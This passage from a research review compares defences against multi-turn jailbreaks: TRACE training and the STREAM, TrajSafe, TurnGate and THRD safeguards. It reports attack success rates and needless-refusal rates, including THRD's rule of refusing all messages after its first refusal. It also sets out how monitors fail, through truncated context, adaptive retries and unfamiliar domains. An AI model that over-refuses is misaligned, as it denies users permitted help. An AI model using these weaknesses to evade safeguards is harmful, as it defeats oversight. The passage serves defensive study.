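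TRACE also made Llama refuse more harmless requests. On the safe questions in XSTest, its refusal rate rose from 5.5% to 17.2%. A weaker version of the gradient penalty reduced this to 12.2%, about the same as W-DOOR's 11.8%. With this version, the average attack success rate was 31.3%, compared with 59.3% for W-DOOR, so a greater tendency to refuse doesn't fully explain TRACE's advantage. But XSTest contains only single requests, so it doesn't measure unnecessary refusals later in a conversation. In one of the paper's example conversations, the trained model discussed common criticisms of politicians, then refused to say which of them people usually direct at the current president.

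### What single-turn training has yet to show

These results are strong evidence that training on fragments can sometimes teach a model to stay safe in conversation. They don't show that whole dialogues are unnecessary, because the researchers didn't train a copy of any model on multi-turn data for comparison. X-Boundary, for example, normally uses multi-turn data, but here it had only the 400 single exchanges.

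In the earlier results, supervised training on multi-turn data cut ActorAttack's success rate on Llama 3 8B by 67% and Crescendo's by 76%. TRACE cut the same attacks' success rates on Llama 3.1 8B by 62% and 44%. The comparison is rough because the models and test conditions differ and the multi-turn data came from ActorAttack itself, but training on dialogues may still work better against Crescendo.

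The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect single-turn training to carry over. In simplified form, it proves that

expected number of unsafe replies ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L

B is the risk the original model would have in the conversations the trained model encounters. ρ is the share of that risk that comes from conversations whose harmful aim matches that of a request in the training data. Δ is how much training reduced the risk on those requests. ε is how much the risk can differ between a single request and a dialogue with the same aim, and L is any new risk elsewhere.

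If training reduces the risk tenfold (Δ = 2.3), ρ is 0.8, and ε and L are zero, the limit falls to 28% of B. With ε = 0.5, it falls to 42%. Once ε reaches 1.15, which allows the dialogue to change the risk by a factor of about three, the formula no longer guarantees any reduction. So the proof, like the argument against fragments, depends on how well behaviour carries over from one kind of history to another. The researchers did not measure ρ, ε or L.

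Very long dialogues remain largely untested. Most of the conversations had ten turns or fewer, and the longest in the set of human-written attacks had 27. The paper lists about 70 turns for X-Teaming, but this is probably the total across several shorter attempts. Replies could run to 1,024 tokens and the context limit was 16,384, so 70 long replies would not fit in one conversation.

The tests also focus on attackers who steer the model towards harmful content, which the model may recognise as it starts to write. In the dialogue about the former partner, the answer about property records is ordinary text that would be fine for most users, so making harmful text less likely doesn't help. The model has to take the threat from turn 3 into account, and TRACE's examples give it no practice at this.

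Finally, none of the attacks was designed to defeat TRACE. Five of the seven adapt to the model's replies, which makes the test fairly demanding, but an attacker who knew about the defence could look for its weak points. Even without that knowledge, X-Teaming succeeded 54% of the time on average and 77% on Qwen-3.5-9B. The reported protection against two single-turn attacks is nearly perfect, but those tests reused existing prompts instead of optimising new ones against the trained models.

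### Safeguards that read the conversation

Developers can also leave the chat model as it is and have a second model follow the conversation. Three such safeguards differ mainly in what they read and when they act:

| Safeguard | What it reads | What it does | Training conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STREAM | The history and the new message | Adds a warning to the message before the chat model replies | 2,177 attack dialogues labelled by people |
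| TrajSafe | The history, its own earlier advice and the new message | Tells the chat model how to reply | Simulated harmful and harmless conversations |
| TurnGate | The history, the new message and the finished reply | Delivers or blocks the reply | About 11,200 simulated dialogues, half of them harmless |

#### STREAM

Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, had people label every turn of their dialogues for harmful intent and severity. The labellers knew the attacker's goal from the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote an explanation for each label, and the researchers trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to produce the explanations and warnings. The chat model receives the warning but can still answer.

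With GPT-4.1 as the chat model, STREAM reduced Crescendo's success rate from 88% to 18% and ActorAttack's from 62% to 14%, but X-Teaming's only from 100% to 90%. An attack counted as successful only if the judge gave the reply the worst score for harmfulness, so some partly harmful replies counted as safe. STREAM also lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 91.3% to 87.2%, a larger drop than with any other safeguard in the comparison. Kuo and colleagues did not measure needless refusals.

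#### TrajSafe

TrajSafe comes from Guo and colleagues, who built the HarmAmp benchmark. It tries to predict where a conversation is heading and isn't limited to giving a warning. It can do nothing, ask about the user's purpose, limit what the reply contains, steer the user towards a safer goal, or have the chat model refuse.

The researchers first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on examples of these actions, then used reinforcement learning. From the same point in a conversation, TrajSafe tried several pieces of advice, and the conversation continued separately from each. The reward for a conversation was

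R = 0.5 × (1 − h) + 0.5 × s

where h is its harmfulness, from 0 to 1, and s scores how often TrajSafe stepped in. If the user had a harmful goal, one or two interventions earned s = 1, and none earned 0. If the goal was harmless, s was 1 only if TrajSafe stayed silent. A single intervention in a harmless four-turn conversation lowered s to 0.225 and the whole reward from 1 to about 0.61.

This is how TrajSafe changed the results on HarmAmp:

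| Chat model | Harmful conversations, before → after | Needless refusals, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% → 9.8% | 8.9% → 11.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4% → 0.8% | 21.2% → 21.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.4% → 0.8% | 12.3% → 15.1% |

The harmless cases here are conversations, unlike those in XSTest, so the second column is better evidence about ordinary use. TrajSafe intervened on only 5% to 6% of the turns in these conversations. It also reduced the share of harmful conversations with Llama from 73% to 15% on tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark not used in its training. But the attackers were simulated users following plans, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may learn to evade TrajSafe.

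#### TurnGate

The same questions can be safe if the assistant answers in general terms and dangerous if it fills in the details, so TurnGate checks the reply as well as the question. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines the right moment to intervene as the first turn where the reply would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful plan. Blocking earlier may hurt someone with an innocent purpose, and blocking later doesn't help because the user already has the information.

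To find these moments, they had an attacking program try many routes to each harmful goal in chemistry or cybersecurity and recorded when it had enough information. They also created harmless dialogues with similar technical language. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these labels to make the correct decision at each turn, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for blocking at the right turn and penalise it for early, late and unnecessary blocks.

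On new dialogues, TurnGate blocked 41% of attacks at exactly the right turn and another 41% too early, and missed 18%. It also blocked 17% of the harmless dialogues, although these were designed to be hard to tell from attacks. Training on labels for individual turns helped it block fewer harmless dialogues. A version trained only on labels for whole dialogues missed fewer attacks (9%) but blocked 39% of the harmless ones.

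Attackers did much better when they could respond to blocks and keep trying other routes. Their success rate was 26% with five attempts and nearly 68% with 25. TurnGate also missed more attacks in subjects outside its training. It missed 50% of cybersecurity attacks after training on chemistry alone, compared with 21% after training on cybersecurity.

### Changing the model or adding a safeguard

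Once training is finished, TRACE needs no extra computation during a conversation, whereas a safeguard has to run at every turn. In Guo and colleagues' tests, TrajSafe increased the average time per turn from 9.6 to 12.9 seconds, and a larger safeguard from OpenAI increased it to 18.3 seconds. Shen and colleagues describe TurnGate's delay as negligible, but a service has to hold back each reply until TurnGate has checked all of it, so users can't read the reply as the chat model writes it.

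A safeguard that reread the whole conversation at each turn would process about 410,000 tokens over the 40-turn dialogue from the first section, which is 20,000 tokens long. Storing the results of earlier computation avoids most of this repeated processing.

A developer can add a safeguard to a model whose parameters they can't access, as Kuo and colleagues did with GPT-4.1, and can update the safeguard without retraining the chat model. A safeguard may also do less damage to the model's other abilities. A version of Qwen3-4B with safety reinforcement learning scored 9 points lower than the original on a knowledge test and 10.6 points lower on following instructions over several turns. With TrajSafe, the losses were 0.2 and 1.1 points. TRACE's small losses suggest that changing the model doesn't have to lower its scores so much.

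Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the safeguard out. Trained refusals are only slightly harder to remove, since TRACE relies on publicly available copies of models with their refusals stripped out.

#### When the conversation is too long for the safeguard

A safeguard has its own length limit, which may be lower than the chat model's. If it drops the oldest turns, as the Zscaler detector described earlier does, it can lose the threat in turn 3 while the chat model still has it. Training the safeguard on whole dialogues would not help, because the early text would still be missing from its input.

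*SoK* suggests updating a risk assessment as each turn arrives, so that a safeguard can consider the whole conversation so far without waiting for it to end. It also recommends that developers report how much of the conversation their monitors observe. A running assessment could keep a record of an early threat, much as OpenAI's safety summaries do, but only if the safeguard recognised the threat's importance at the time.

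Ordinary summaries may not be enough for safety classifiers to detect attacks. Shen and colleagues had Qwen3-4B summarise each dialogue for two existing classifiers. Llama Guard still missed 99% of the attacks, and Qwen Guard missed 82%, up from 79% without the summaries. The full dialogues were available in this test, so the summaries did not have to make up for lost text, but they did little to bring out the harmful pattern.

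#### Whether safeguards need dialogue data too

Adding a safeguard mostly shifts the need for multi-turn data from the chat model to the safeguard. MTSA and SaFeR-Steer use simulated conversations to train the chat model, while TrajSafe and TurnGate use them to train the safeguard. The data helps. STREAM's small model reduced the average attack success rate on GPT-4.1 from 83% to only 79% before it was trained, and to 41% afterwards. A version of TrajSafe that relied on instructions alone intervened on about 95% of the turns in harmless conversations.

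*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that good results are possible without such training. Its safeguard uses prompts to rate the risk of the new message, look for escalation in the history and check whether the previous reply may have helped an attacker, then combines the results into one score. It cut X-Teaming's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 100% to 4%, while raising needless refusals on XSTest only from 9.6% to 12.4%. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) criticises both THRD and TurnGate for reducing a conversation to a single score, and proposes separate checks on the user's intent, claims about context, consistency and the final reply.

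THRD achieves this partly by refusing everything after its first refusal in a conversation. Ma and colleagues chose this rule to keep attackers from trying again, but XSTest contains only single requests, so it can't measure how the rule affects ordinary users. If THRD wrongly refused 0.5% of harmless messages, independently of one another, it would shut down 22% of harmless 50-turn conversations.

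TurnGate currently has a similar rule and ends the conversation after a block, although Shen and colleagues say they could extend it to let the conversation continue. STREAM and TrajSafe let the conversation go on.

Short training conversations are another limit. HarmAmp's plans average about four steps, and Shen and colleagues leave longer conversations with several aims to future work. A safeguard can read 40 turns without having been trained to connect the last turn to the third.
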